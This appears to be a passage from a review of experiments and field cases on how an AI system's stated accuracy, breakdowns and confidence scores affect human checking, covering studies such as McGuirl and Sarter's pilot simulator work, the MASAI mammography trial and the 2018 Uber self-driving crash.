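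Being cautious took little effort in this task because anyone who looked carefully could see which colour was more common. People were better at it than the AI system, and in the third experiment those who had its help made more errors than those who worked without it, even with the warning. The same warning would be less useful to a reviewer who can't tell a good answer from a bad one. None of the experiments included a group that was told which samples the system got wrong, so they can't show how much a breakdown of its errors would have added.

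### Practice at finding errors

Hotel reviews are a harder test, because most people are poor at spotting fake ones. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tried to teach people to evaluate an AI system's advice on such reviews by having them debug it. For each of eight practice reviews, participants saw the system's verdict, with highlights on the words it had treated as signs of a genuine or fake review. They said whether the verdict was right and corrected the highlighting. Feedback then gave the right answer and listed the highlighting errors they had missed, such as marking "hotel" as a sign of a fake review.

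The analysis covers 234 people, including a control group of 57 who judged the same eight reviews without the exercise or any feedback. Everyone also judged ten reviews before this stage and ten after it, with a system that was right on eight of each ten, and nobody saw an accuracy figure.

The exercise didn't help. Among the people who did it, accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, the only statistically significant change among those below.

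| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the system's answer after disagreeing | 34% | 28% |
| Adopted correct advice when their first answer was wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept a correct first answer when the advice was wrong | 64% | 61% |

The last two rows suggest that people became no better at distinguishing good advice from bad. They followed the system less, but they didn't keep their own correct answers more often.

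One reason may be that the practice reviews made the system look less accurate than it was, since half of its verdicts there were wrong, compared with a fifth in the main task. Participants already underestimated its accuracy. Before the exercise, they thought it had been right on about six of the first ten reviews, when it had been right on eight, and their estimate was about the same afterwards. Switching fell most, from 39% to 29%, among those who saw the system's worst errors first, although the order of the practice reviews made no significant difference.

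The exercise may not have caused the decline. When He and colleagues compared how much people changed across all four groups, including the control group, they found no significant differences. Sessions lasted 51 minutes on average, so tiredness could have played a part.

The practice also gave people no simple rule for recognising cases the system was likely to get wrong. They learned that it was sometimes wrong and that its highlighted words could mislead, but they had to work out for themselves what the bad verdicts had in common. A developer who has tested the system on thousands of reviews could find this out much more easily.

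### Better beliefs and the same decisions

A person can read a breakdown, believe it and still make the same decisions. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) found something close to this in an experiment on how people revise their beliefs, reported in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. Their 377 participants estimated the chance that the person in each of 160 face photographs was over 21. They then saw an AI system's prediction of whether the person was more likely to be over or under 21, and could revise their estimates.

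About half the participants received no information about the system's accuracy. The others read that it was right about 76% of the time and did better than most humans. With every piece of advice, they also saw that the system was right about 83% of the time for people who were actually over 21 and about 70% of the time for people who were under 21.

Participants who saw this information later judged "over 21" advice to be 5.8 percentage points more accurate than the others did, which was closer to the truth. But both groups revised their own estimates in much the same way, and the accuracy of their final answers did not differ significantly. Across both groups, people were right 62% of the time before the advice and 66% after it. They would have been right 76% of the time if they had always followed it.

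The type of breakdown may be part of the reason. Someone looking at a face doesn't know the person's true age, so she can't tell which of the two rates applies. She needs to know how often the system is right when it labels a face "over 21" and when it labels one "under 21". These rates can be calculated from the same 160 faces, half of which belonged to people over 21.

| | System said over 21 | System said under 21 | Share correct |
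|---|---|---|---|
| 80 people over 21 | 66 | 14 | 83% |
| 80 people under 21 | 24 | 56 | 70% |
| Share of this advice that was correct | 73% | 80% | 76% |

The system was right more often about people over 21 (83%) than about people under 21 (70%), but its "under 21" advice was more reliable than its "over 21" advice. A participant who thought these figures described the two kinds of advice would have wrongly concluded that "over 21" advice was more reliable. On average, the informed participants did think so, estimating that "over 21" advice was right 71% of the time and "under 21" advice 62%. But people who had seen no figures made the same mistake, with average estimates of 65% and 58%, so the breakdown can't have been the main cause.

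A clearer breakdown might not have changed behaviour either. In a pilot study, Kovach and colleagues told some people how accurate the system was for each kind of advice and found no difference in behaviour between them and people who were not told.

Another explanation is that the breakdown gave people no reason to treat the two kinds of advice differently. Both were right much more often than the participants were on their own, so following either would usually have helped. This fits the earlier break-even rule, under which separate error rates matter only if they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Cabrera and colleagues described kinds of case in which the system was usually wrong, whereas these participants learned only that a fairly good system was somewhat better in one situation than in another.

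It is harder to explain why the 76% figure had so little effect. Participants left their estimate unchanged in 79% of all cases. Someone who thinks there is a 45% chance that a person is over 21 should raise her estimate to 69% after "over 21" advice, if the system's errors are unrelated to what she noticed in the photograph. Participants who started between 40% and 50% raised theirs by about eight points on average. The calculation may overstate how far they should have moved, because the system may have erred on the same faces that they found difficult.

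### A breakdown against a single figure

Of these studies, only Cabrera and colleagues' compared a headline figure alone with the same figure plus a breakdown.

| Study | What people learned | Compared with | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagheri and Jamieson | How reliability depended on context | Earlier experiments without this information | Failure detection and eye scanning |
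| Bowden and colleagues | Whether to expect constant or varying reliability | The same failure at times of high or low expected reliability | Detection of one failure |
| Cabrera and colleagues | 90% overall, plus accuracy in weak groups | 90% alone, or no AI | Correct answers |
| Vicente and Matute | How often AI errs, or that it can | No such information | Errors, especially where the advice was wrong |
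| He and colleagues (debugging) | Examples of good and bad advice | Before the exercise, and a control group | Agreement, switching and correct answers |
| Kovach and colleagues | 76% overall, plus accuracy by true age group | No accuracy information | Changes in belief after advice |

In Cabrera and colleagues' direct comparison, the breakdown made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. The significant results in the earlier table come from comparing people who had the breakdown with people who had no AI, except for the result on woodpeckers, one of six weak groups the researchers examined.

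But the study was too small to show that breakdowns don't work. After exclusions, each group had about 23 people. Judging by the widths of the published intervals, overall accuracy in the review and bird tasks had to differ by around eight percentage points to count as significant. A breakdown that raised accuracy by five points would be valuable in most offices, but the gain would probably not have been significant in this experiment.

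Only the two human-factors studies measured monitoring, which is the closest behavior studied here to deciding whether to check. The machine-learning experiments, like the speed-dating ones, required an answer for every case, so they couldn't show whether people would have skipped any. Time spent on each case might have shown whether people given a breakdown moved their effort from safe cases to risky ones. Cabrera and colleagues recorded these times, but the data were too erratic to use, probably because online workers often take breaks in the middle of a task.

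### Small groups and chance

The breakdowns in the machine-learning experiments described the system's performance on the cases people saw, because the researchers had fixed the errors in advance or calculated the rates from the same images. A supplier has to estimate the rates from a test that may contain few cases of each kind.

Suppose a system gets 16 of 20 claims right in one group and 19 of 20 in another. Its estimated accuracy is 80% in the first group (95% interval about 58% to 92%) and 95% in the second (about 76% to 99%). If the system were equally accurate in both, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time, so the gap is weak grounds for moving reviewers from the second group to the first.

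The danger grows with the number of groups. If a system is 90% accurate on every kind of claim and is tested on ten kinds with 20 claims each, there is about a 76% chance that at least one kind will score 80% or lower. A manager looking for weak spots will therefore usually find a group that seems weak, even though none is. If she tests that group again with new claims, its score will probably rise, and she may credit whatever she changed in the meantime.

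To estimate an accuracy of about 80% for one group of cases to within five percentage points, a supplier needs roughly 250 cases from that group. For rare kinds of claim, that may be more than an office sees in a year. The groups for which a separate figure would be most useful often have too few cases to support one.

### When groups contain different cases

A large test removes most of the noise but doesn't explain why groups differ. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model will generally perform differently across groups whose members differ. They call a breakdown a "disaggregated evaluation" and focus mainly on breakdowns by race, ethnicity or gender in medicine.

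For example, suppose some patients have a 5% chance of a disease and others a 40% chance, and no available information can narrow this down. The best guess for every patient is "no disease", which is wrong for 5% of the first kind and 40% of the second. A model that makes this guess will be 91.5% accurate for a group in which 10% of patients are high-risk, and 84.5% accurate for a group in which 30% are. The model treats similar patients identically, and no model with the same information could be more accurate for either group.

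The same thing can happen when an insurance company breaks accuracy down by branch. The earlier system is right on 99% of routine claims and 79% of hard ones. If 5% of the northern branch's claims are hard and 30% of the southern branch's are, the system will be right on 98% of claims in the north and 93% in the south. A manager might conclude that the system handles southern claims badly, although its accuracy on each kind of claim is the same in both branches.

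The extra errors in the south are real, and she may need more reviewers there. But it would be a mistake to have them read every southern claim, since most are routine. With the costs in the earlier claims example, checking everything in the south would gain $1,600 per 1,000 claims. Checking only the hard claims in both branches would gain $4,480 for 1,000 claims from each, with about a third of the work. If staff can't recognise hard claims in advance, though, the branch may be the best guide to which claims to check.

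Equal scores can hide a difference in the same way. At a western branch, the system might be right on 95% of routine claims and only 55% of hard ones. If 5% of the branch's claims are hard, it will score 93%, the same as the south, even though the system is worse there on both kinds of claim. Pfohl and colleagues suggest weighting the cases to give the groups the same mix before comparing them. This would reveal the problem in the west, as long as the test had recorded what made a claim hard.

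The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two groups. The fraud detector described earlier catches 80% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. In a branch where 1% of claims are fraudulent, it is 97.8% accurate and 29% of its flags are right. In a branch where 20% are fraudulent, it is only 94.4% accurate, but 91% of its flags are right. Reviewers in the second branch have more reason to believe a flag, but also more reason to check the claims the detector passes, since about one in 21 of those is fraudulent, compared with one in 490 in the first branch.

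These corrections assume that the test cases represent the claims the office handles. Pfohl and colleagues warn that when they don't, neither an ordinary breakdown nor a weighted one can be trusted without some knowledge of how the cases came to be included. Suppose an office counts a decision as wrong only if the customer successfully contests it, and the system is wrong on 6% of claims in both north and south. If northern customers successfully contest half of the wrong decisions and southern customers a tenth, the recorded accuracy will be 97% in the north and 99.4% in the south. A manager who followed this breakdown would take reviewers away from the south, where customers are less likely to contest wrong decisions. Collecting more records of the same kind would make her more confident in the breakdown without correcting it.

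## Experiments with intervals and case-by-case confidence

A supplier with too few test cases for a reliable breakdown can still report uncertainty. It can put an interval around the headline figure, as in "97% accurate, 95% interval 96% to 98%". If the system estimates how likely each output is to be correct, the supplier can also print that estimate beside the output. People call both of these "confidence", but only the estimates for individual outputs help a reviewer decide which ones to doubt.

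The interval shows how precisely a test has measured the system's average accuracy. A manager whose office handles 10,000 claims a month can use it to estimate that roughly 200 to 400 decisions will be wrong, but it is the same for every claim. Case-by-case confidence might be 99% for one claim and 60% for the next, so a reviewer with time for only one knows which to open. Testing the system on a million claims would make the interval very narrow, but the manager still wouldn't know which 3% of next month's decisions were wrong.

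Researchers' wording can blur the difference between intervals and case-by-case confidence. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Alarcon, Jessup and colleagues (2024) studied how 130 people perceived image-sorting models, one of which gave "confidence intervals" about its individual decisions. Statisticians normally use that term for a range around an estimate such as an average.

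### Ranges around a number

No published experiment appears to have tested whether showing an interval around an AI system's stated accuracy changes how people trust, follow or check the system. The closest evidence is about intervals around other numbers.

The largest body of evidence comes from *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023), which reports twelve experiments with 17,615 people. In ten of them, participants predicted a number in an upcoming sports game, such as the total points in an American football match, and then saw a prediction from a statistical model or, in one experiment, from a human adviser. Usually they chose, game by game, whether their own prediction or the one they were shown would determine their bonus. Some participants saw only a best guess, such as 45 points, while others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between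 30 and 60.

People who saw the range chose the adviser's prediction about three percentage points more often. The difference was in this direction in nine of the ten sports experiments and was statistically significant in five. If managers reacted the same way, adding an interval to "97% accurate" would make them rely on the system slightly more.

Gaertig and Simmons suggest two reasons. An adviser who admits uncertainty may seem more credible, and people whose own prediction falls outside the range may conclude that they were wrong. The second reason would hardly apply to a manager, who has no estimate of her own to compare with the supplier's.

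The extra reliance usually helped, because the model predicted better than the participants did. But the range had a similar effect whether the advice was good or bad. In one experiment, the researchers made some of the advice worse by moving each prediction five to eight hits up or down at random.

The size of the effect also didn't depend on whether people saw a 75% or a 95% interval. This doesn't show that people ignore the width of a range, because a 75% interval and a wider 95% interval around the same estimate describe the same uncertainty. The claims manager needs to distinguish a test of 100 claims from a test of 1,000, but the experiments didn't vary how much data lay behind a prediction.

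The sports ranges resembled an interval around a headline figure in that they had the same width for every game within an experiment, such as 15 points on either side. People therefore couldn't use them to tell which predictions to doubt. One experiment also came closer to a manager's decision by making people choose once for all seven games, but its 376 participants were too few to measure an effect of three points.

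Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether people believe a number that comes with a range. Their paper, *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. According to AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*, stating the uncertainty in numbers made people less confident in the figure but did not make them lose trust in its source. Gaertig and Simmons cite work by Joslyn and LeClerc, who found that people trusted scientists' climate projections more when the projections included a 90% interval.

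Trust in a source doesn't determine how much checking people will do. A manager might trust a supplier more for admitting that its interval runs from 92% to 99%, and so take the 92% seriously and keep more reviewers. She might also feel reassured and keep fewer. Only an experiment that measured checking could show which happens.

The effect may also depend on how uncertainty is presented. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a field study of gig drivers who used an AI decision aid, found that different presentations affected trust and reliance differently. At one stage, drivers' willingness to keep relying on the aid depended partly on how accurate they thought its estimate had been.

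A manager can also misread an interval as the range of results she will see each day. Even if the office knew that the system's accuracy was exactly 97%, the number of errors in a day of 100 claims would usually range from zero to six. A manager who took "96% to 98%" as a daily forecast would see an ordinary day with six errors as a sign that the system was failing.

### Calibrated confidence

Case-by-case confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right at every confidence level. For example, about 80% of the outputs given 80% confidence should be correct.

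To apply the break-even rule to individual claims, a manager needs calibrated confidence levels, but calibration alone isn't enough. In the earlier example of 9,000 routine claims and 1,000 hard ones, the break-even error rate was 5%, so the manager checks every claim with a confidence level below 95%. The table shows the results for four versions of the system that make identical decisions but print different confidence levels.

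| Version | Confidence on routine claims (99% right) | Confidence on hard claims (79% right) | Claims she checks | Net gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 79% | Hard claims | +$12,800 |
| B | 97% | 97% | None | $0 |
| C | 99% | 96% | None | $0 |
| D | 90% | 60% | All | −$16,000 |

Version B is perfectly calibrated, since 97% of its outputs are right, but it only repeats the headline figure beside every claim. To be useful, confidence also has to be higher for claims that are more likely to be right.

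A common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error:

expected calibration error = sum over confidence levels of (share of outputs at that level × gap between confidence and accuracy).

For version C this is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 17, or 1.7 percentage points, which sounds small. But the whole error falls on the hard claims and leads the manager to leave them all unchecked. The measure is an average, so it can hide a weak spot just as a headline accuracy figure can.

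Version D's error is much larger, at 10 points, but may be easier to repair. It ranks the claims correctly, so a manager who compared its confidence with actual results could lower her threshold from 95% to, say, 75% and check only the hard claims.

### Pilots and a changing display

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) compared a headline figure with case-by-case confidence. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator, with an automated aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Fifteen knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other 15 saw continually updated information about the aid's confidence.

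Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

*Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012) reports that the headline figure was 70% and that the display showed the aid's confidence for the current approach and the previous four. Pilots who had only the 70% figure made about twice as many errors as those who saw the display. They were also more likely to follow the aid when they shouldn't have, especially when busy.

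This is the strongest evidence that case-by-case confidence can help users in ways a headline figure can't. The groups were small, though, and the aid failed often. If it had been wrong 3% of the time instead of 30%, pilots would have had few chances to benefit from the display. They could also see how the aircraft responded to their actions, which gave them another way to find out that the aid's advice was wrong.

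The pilots also had to watch a panel for an equipment failure, which occurred once per session. Everyone in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the confidence display required no extra attention. Price objects that a task everyone fails can't show whether one group had less attention to spare.

Price's own experiment found no benefit from displaying a system's confidence. Participants chose among prescription drug plans with the help of a system's recommendation, and some also saw its confidence as a number, a chart, a colour or a facial expression. Their trust and performance did not differ from those of participants who saw no confidence display. Price suspects that participants may have relied on the system's reliability instead. Choosing a drug plan already involves many comparisons, and Price argues that people with little attention to spare can't use another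 piece of information.

A headline accuracy figure may weaken the effect of case-by-case confidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* describes an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which showing a model's confidence as a percentage had limited effects on people's reliance on the model when they also saw its stated accuracy.

### Following confidence without following it far enough

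In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), Spain and Bliss found that people can respond strongly to calibrated confidence and still use it poorly. In their study, 41 students saw simulated radar images for one second each and said whether an enemy target was present. An aid then displayed its confidence that there was one, as 75%, 50% or 25%. These values were calibrated, because targets appeared in the matching percentage of images at each confidence level.

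With clear images, students reported a target 77% of the time when the aid was 75% confident, 52% when it was 50% confident and 34% when it was 25% confident. Their reports closely followed the aid's confidence. The published averages can also be used to calculate how often the students were right.

| Aid's confidence that a target was present | Students correct, clear images | Students correct, poor images | Correct if they always chose the likelier answer |
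|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 70% | 64% | 75% |
| 50% | 62% | 52% | 50% |
| 25% | 70% | 53% | 75% |

When the aid favoured one answer, the students would have done better to choose it every time. Instead, they reported a target about as often as one appeared. Matching these rates is the wrong standard, for the reason given earlier in discussing how often people agree with a 95% accurate system. The loss was greatest with poor images, which gave the students the least information.

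Spain and Bliss emphasise a drawback of showing an aid's confidence. With clear images, students reported a target in 26% of the empty images when the aid was 25% confident and in 63% when it was 75% confident. They compare this to automation bias. However, a student who reported a target every time the aid was 75% confident would have raised a false alarm on every empty image at that level and still been right more often than the students were. More false alarms are not a sign of bias when they come with a larger drop in missed targets.

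The aid's reputation also affected students' judgments. Some students read that the aid was highly advanced with superior test scores, and others that it was obsolete with inferior ones. With poor images and 75% confidence, students reported a target 85% of the time with the "advanced" aid and 74% with the "obsolete" one, although the confidence meant the same for both. With clear images, the description made no significant difference. A general claim about a system may still influence reviewers who see its confidence in each output, particularly when they can't judge the case well themselves.

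### Why better-placed trust did not improve accuracy

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) wanted people to trust a model more when it was likely to be right and less when it wasn't. They asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in a 1994 US census data set earned more than $50,000 a year, given eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and years of education.

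After 20 practice cases, each worker judged 40 more. For each one, the worker made a prediction, received information about the model, and then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the model's. Some workers read how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people, while others saw no confidence information.

The researchers had checked that the model was well calibrated. They gave each worker eight cases from each of five confidence bands, from 50–60% up to 90–100%. The midpoints of these bands average 75%, and the model was right on 75% of the cases. On an ordinary sample, with fewer low-confidence cases, it was right about 84% of the time.

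Workers switched to the model's prediction about equally often at every confidence level when they weren't shown its confidence. When they were shown it, they switched significantly more often in cases where the model was over 80% confident. The same pattern appeared among workers who had to decide whether to hand a case to the model without seeing its prediction. Their decision is closer to a manager's choice to let some outputs through unread.

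Even so, the workers' final decisions were no more accurate. They had been right 65% of the time on their own, and the model was more accurate than they were in every confidence band, including the lowest. As in the speed-dating experiment, switching to the model's answer was therefore usually the better choice, and a low confidence score gave workers no good reason to keep their own answers.

High scores did give workers a reason to switch more often, but switching could gain them little because they already agreed with the model on most of the easy cases. Suppose the model is right on 95 of 100 cases from the top band, the worker is right on 85 and they disagree on 14. The model must be right in 12 of the disagreements and the worker in two. If seeing the confidence makes her switch in an extra 30% of the disagreements, she gains three correct answers per 100 cases in that band. Since the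 band contains a fifth of all cases, her overall accuracy rises by only 0.6 percentage points, far too little to detect with 72 people.

Zhang and colleagues tried to give some workers an advantage over the model. They trained a second version without marital status, the most important of the eight facts, and told these workers that they had a fact the model lacked. This made no significant difference to how often workers switched. The second version was still right 83% of the time, so the remaining facts must have contained most of what marital status could add. A reviewer may likewise learn little from a document that the system didn't have.

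*Why not both?* (2023), by contrast, reports that showing people a model's uncertainty was enough to improve their performance, and that people's self-confidence strongly influenced the accuracy they reached with the model. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' explanation, which predicts different results for different combinations of people and models.

### When the confidence is wrong

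In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a study published in 2026 at AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues examined how people respond to misleading confidence. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI system's answer, given with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The system was right on ten of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people without help were right only about 26% of the time.

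The researchers called a label calibrated if it showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one, and miscalibrated if it showed the reverse. Eight puzzles had calibrated labels, seven had miscalibrated labels, and on the remaining five the system had medium confidence. Advice with calibrated labels raised accuracy by 20 percentage points (95% interval 18 to 23), while advice with miscalibrated labels raised it by 2 points (0 to 4).

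Their measures of bias imply that when participants had first answered wrongly and the system was right, they adopted its answer about six times in ten if it had high confidence and about one time in six if it had low confidence. The measures also imply that when participants had first answered correctly and the system was wrong, they gave up their answer about a third of the time if its confidence was high and about an eighth of the time if it was low. The labels had a large effect on people's willingness to accept both good and bad advice.

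Over the whole session, the labels were scarcely better than chance, so they deserved little of this influence. Of the 15 high or low labels, eight pointed the right way and seven the wrong way. Participants rated calibrated advice as slightly more useful, 2.21 compared with 2.09 on a four-point scale, and Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants sensed the mismatches. But the label made a bigger difference, with ratings of 2.48 for high confidence and 1.87 for low. A somewhat larger share of high labels among the calibrated puzzles could therefore explain the smaller gap, even if nobody noticed a mismatch.

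A real system's confidence labels would probably also produce a smaller gain than 20 points. The calibrated labels in the experiment showed whether each answer was right, whereas under ordinary calibration, one in five answers with 80% confidence is wrong. Everyone also saw the puzzles in the same order, and the two kinds of label appeared on different puzzles. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that learning or differences in difficulty may have affected the comparison.

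In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers used real models instead of simulated advice. Their 135 participants each sorted 192 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as dogs and trucks, with help from one of three image classifiers. One classifier was less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. Some participants saw only the classifier's top answer, while others saw its confidence in each category, shown in shades of green.

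Showing confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier, lowered them by 23% with the worst, and made no significant difference with the middle one. Someone who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would be right about 82% of the time with the best classifier and about 75% with the worst.

The least accurate classifier was also the worst calibrated, so its confidence may have misled people. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues note that their experiment can't separate the effect of poor calibration from that of low accuracy. The shaded display also showed several possible answers instead of one, which alone could have changed people's decisions. The harm occurred even though participants learned the correct answer after every photograph, and an office whose reviewers seldom get such feedback has less protection against it.

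People may fail to notice that a system's confidence is misleading. In the first of two experiments in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), participants' accuracy gains differed significantly between two calibration conditions, but their trust in the system did not. A manager who asks reviewers whether they trust a system's confidence scores may therefore learn little about whether the scores are right.

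When people notice that a system's confident answers are wrong, they may stop believing it altogether. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* that language systems are often poorly calibrated and that confident but wrong answers undermine users' trust.

### What the reviewer has to add

The logic-puzzle participants gained from calibrated confidence even though they knew less than the system. Zhang and colleagues' workers also usually did better by accepting the model's answer than by keeping their own. But an office that already has the system's output needs to know whether review improves it, which requires a reviewer who is better than the system on the cases she receives.

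If she replaces the system's decision on some share of the cases, then

change in accuracy = share of cases sent to her × (her accuracy on them − the system's accuracy on them).

A reviewer's accuracy on all claims is irrelevant here, because the claims on which a system has low confidence are often hard for people too. The table applies the formula to two reviewers who each receive a tenth of the claims. Both are right on 95% of routine claims, but only one has information about the hard claims that the system lacked.

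| | Confidence picks out the hard claims | Confidence is useless and picks a random tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right on 95% of hard claims | +1.6 points | −0.2 points |
| Reviewer right on 75% of hard claims | −0.4 points | −0.4 points |

Review improves accuracy only when the system's confidence helps identify its likely errors and the reviewer knows something that lets her correct them. If the confidence is no help in finding errors, even the better reviewer lowers accuracy, because most of the claims she receives are routine ones, which she gets right 95% of the time and the system gets right 99% of the time. If the confidence is good but the reviewer knows nothing that would help her correct the errors, the office sends its hardest claims to someone who is slightly less accurate on them than the system.

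In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people put in less effort when the AI system made a confident prediction. They also gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the quality of their own information and less because they underestimated the system.

Spending less effort on confident predictions is sensible if those predictions are nearly always right. Agarwal and colleagues' best policy goes further. It automates the confident cases and sends the uncertain ones to people, who see the system's full prediction. An office could do the same with version A of the claims system and have reviewers read the 1,000 hard claims. Version C reports 96% confidence on those claims, so a rule that automated everything above 95% would let all 210 errors in them through unread.

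## Organisations that changed the amount of human review

A Swedish trial tested a policy close to Agarwal and colleagues' on real patients. Software scored each mammogram for risk, and one or two radiologists read it, depending on the score. Unusually, the trial also measured what happened to errors. Organisations seldom publish everything an outsider needs to judge a decision to change the amount of review: what performance figure existed, whether the decision-makers cited it, how the amount of review changed and what happened to errors afterwards.

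### One radiologist or two

In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial compared this with a method that used software to decide how many readers each scan needed. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two methods (HealthDay, 2026). *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read the scans the software rated as low or intermediate risk, and two read those it rated as high risk. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

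The new method reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. A radiologist still looked at every scan, but less risky scans no longer had a second reading. If every scan previously had two readings, a 44% cut implies that about one in eight still did.

| Per 1,000 women | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
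|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines interval cancers as those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They correspond to the fraudulent claims that a detector passes. A hospital that counted only the cancers it found at screening would not learn about them.

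*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, summarises an interim safety analysis of the trial's first 80,033 women. AI-supported reading found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and double reading found 5.1, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Radiologists recalled 2.2% of women in the AI group for further tests and 2.0% in the double-reading group, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both. These results suggested that detection had not fallen, but the researchers still had to wait for the data on interval cancers.

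The final rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI-supported reading, but this difference could easily be due to chance. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 interval cancers with AI-supported reading and 93 without it. A rough 95% interval from these counts runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported reading was worse by more than a preset margin, and it was not. The result therefore supports the claim that radiologists can do far fewer readings without missing many more cancers. It is weaker evidence that the software reduces the number they miss.

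The rates in the table also imply that screening found about 81% of the cancers in the AI-supported group and 74% in the other group. The expert panel reports that this difference was statistically significant and that both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

Some of the extra detections may have made little difference to the women concerned. For every 1,000 women, AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers at screening, but only 0.2 fewer cancers were diagnosed between screenings. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed in that interval. Some might have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The panel takes a more favourable view because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early was useful.

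In laboratory studies, readers missed more cancers when software left them unmarked, which gave reason to worry about this kind of screening. This may also have happened in the trial, but the results show that any such losses did not outweigh the gains from the software's marks and from concentrating second readings on risky scans. Because the researchers introduced the marks and the risk scores together, the trial can't show how much each contributed.

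In the trial, the number of radiologists who read a scan depended on that scan's score, not on a headline accuracy figure. The researchers kept a control group at the old level of review so they could tell whether reducing it led to more missed cancers.

### Uber's second operator

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in self-driving mode struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two employees in each test car. This car had one. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it.

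The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents in the United States. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how Uber reduced the staff in each test car from two people to one. Previously, one employee sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, while the other used a laptop to follow the car's path and record unusual events. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. Uber told investigators that this was an operational decision that allowed it to run more test cars, and that a new tablet had made the recording simple enough for one person.

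Neither reason concerns how well the system drove, and the NTSB's account of the decision includes no performance figure. Fortune (2018), citing a New York Times report, adds that Uber made the change despite some employees' safety concerns.

Uber's available performance figures were not reassuring. *Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress* (Morris, 2017) cites internal documents obtained by the news site Recode, which showed that drivers had to take over from the system once every 0.8 miles in one week of March 2017, slightly more often than in January. A year later, the company was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, according to a caption on Dailymotion's *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash*.

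Uber's earlier and target takeover rates may not cover the same kinds of events. If they do, a car on Uber's 11.2-mile test loop in Tempe would have needed 14 takeovers per lap at the earlier rate and fewer than one at the target rate. Such an improvement could make one operator seem sufficient, but there is no evidence that Uber's managers reasoned this way.

Miles per intervention is also a risky guide to how many operators a car needs, because it depends on how closely they watch. If an operator is looking at her phone when the car makes a mistake that causes no harm, she doesn't intervene and the figure improves. A company that removed the second operator might find that its cars go further between interventions only because fewer people are noticing mistakes.

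Uber cut the number of people watching each car from two to one, but this doesn't mean that it employed fewer operators. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* lists 254 operators, working in ten shift teams, and 40 test cars in Tempe at the time of the crash. A company with a fixed staff can put one person in each car instead of two and run twice as many cars, so its payroll alone wouldn't show the reduction in review.

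The second person might have made a difference in the crash. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had also designed it to delay emergency braking for one second, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms and partly to let the operator take over. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

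The second employee's duties included calling out road signs and identifying when the car drove abnormally. That employee might have been looking at the laptop at the crucial moment, but the NTSB notes that a colleague also reminds the driver of her responsibilities. It concluded that removing the second employee had increased the demands on the driver and taken away a safeguard.

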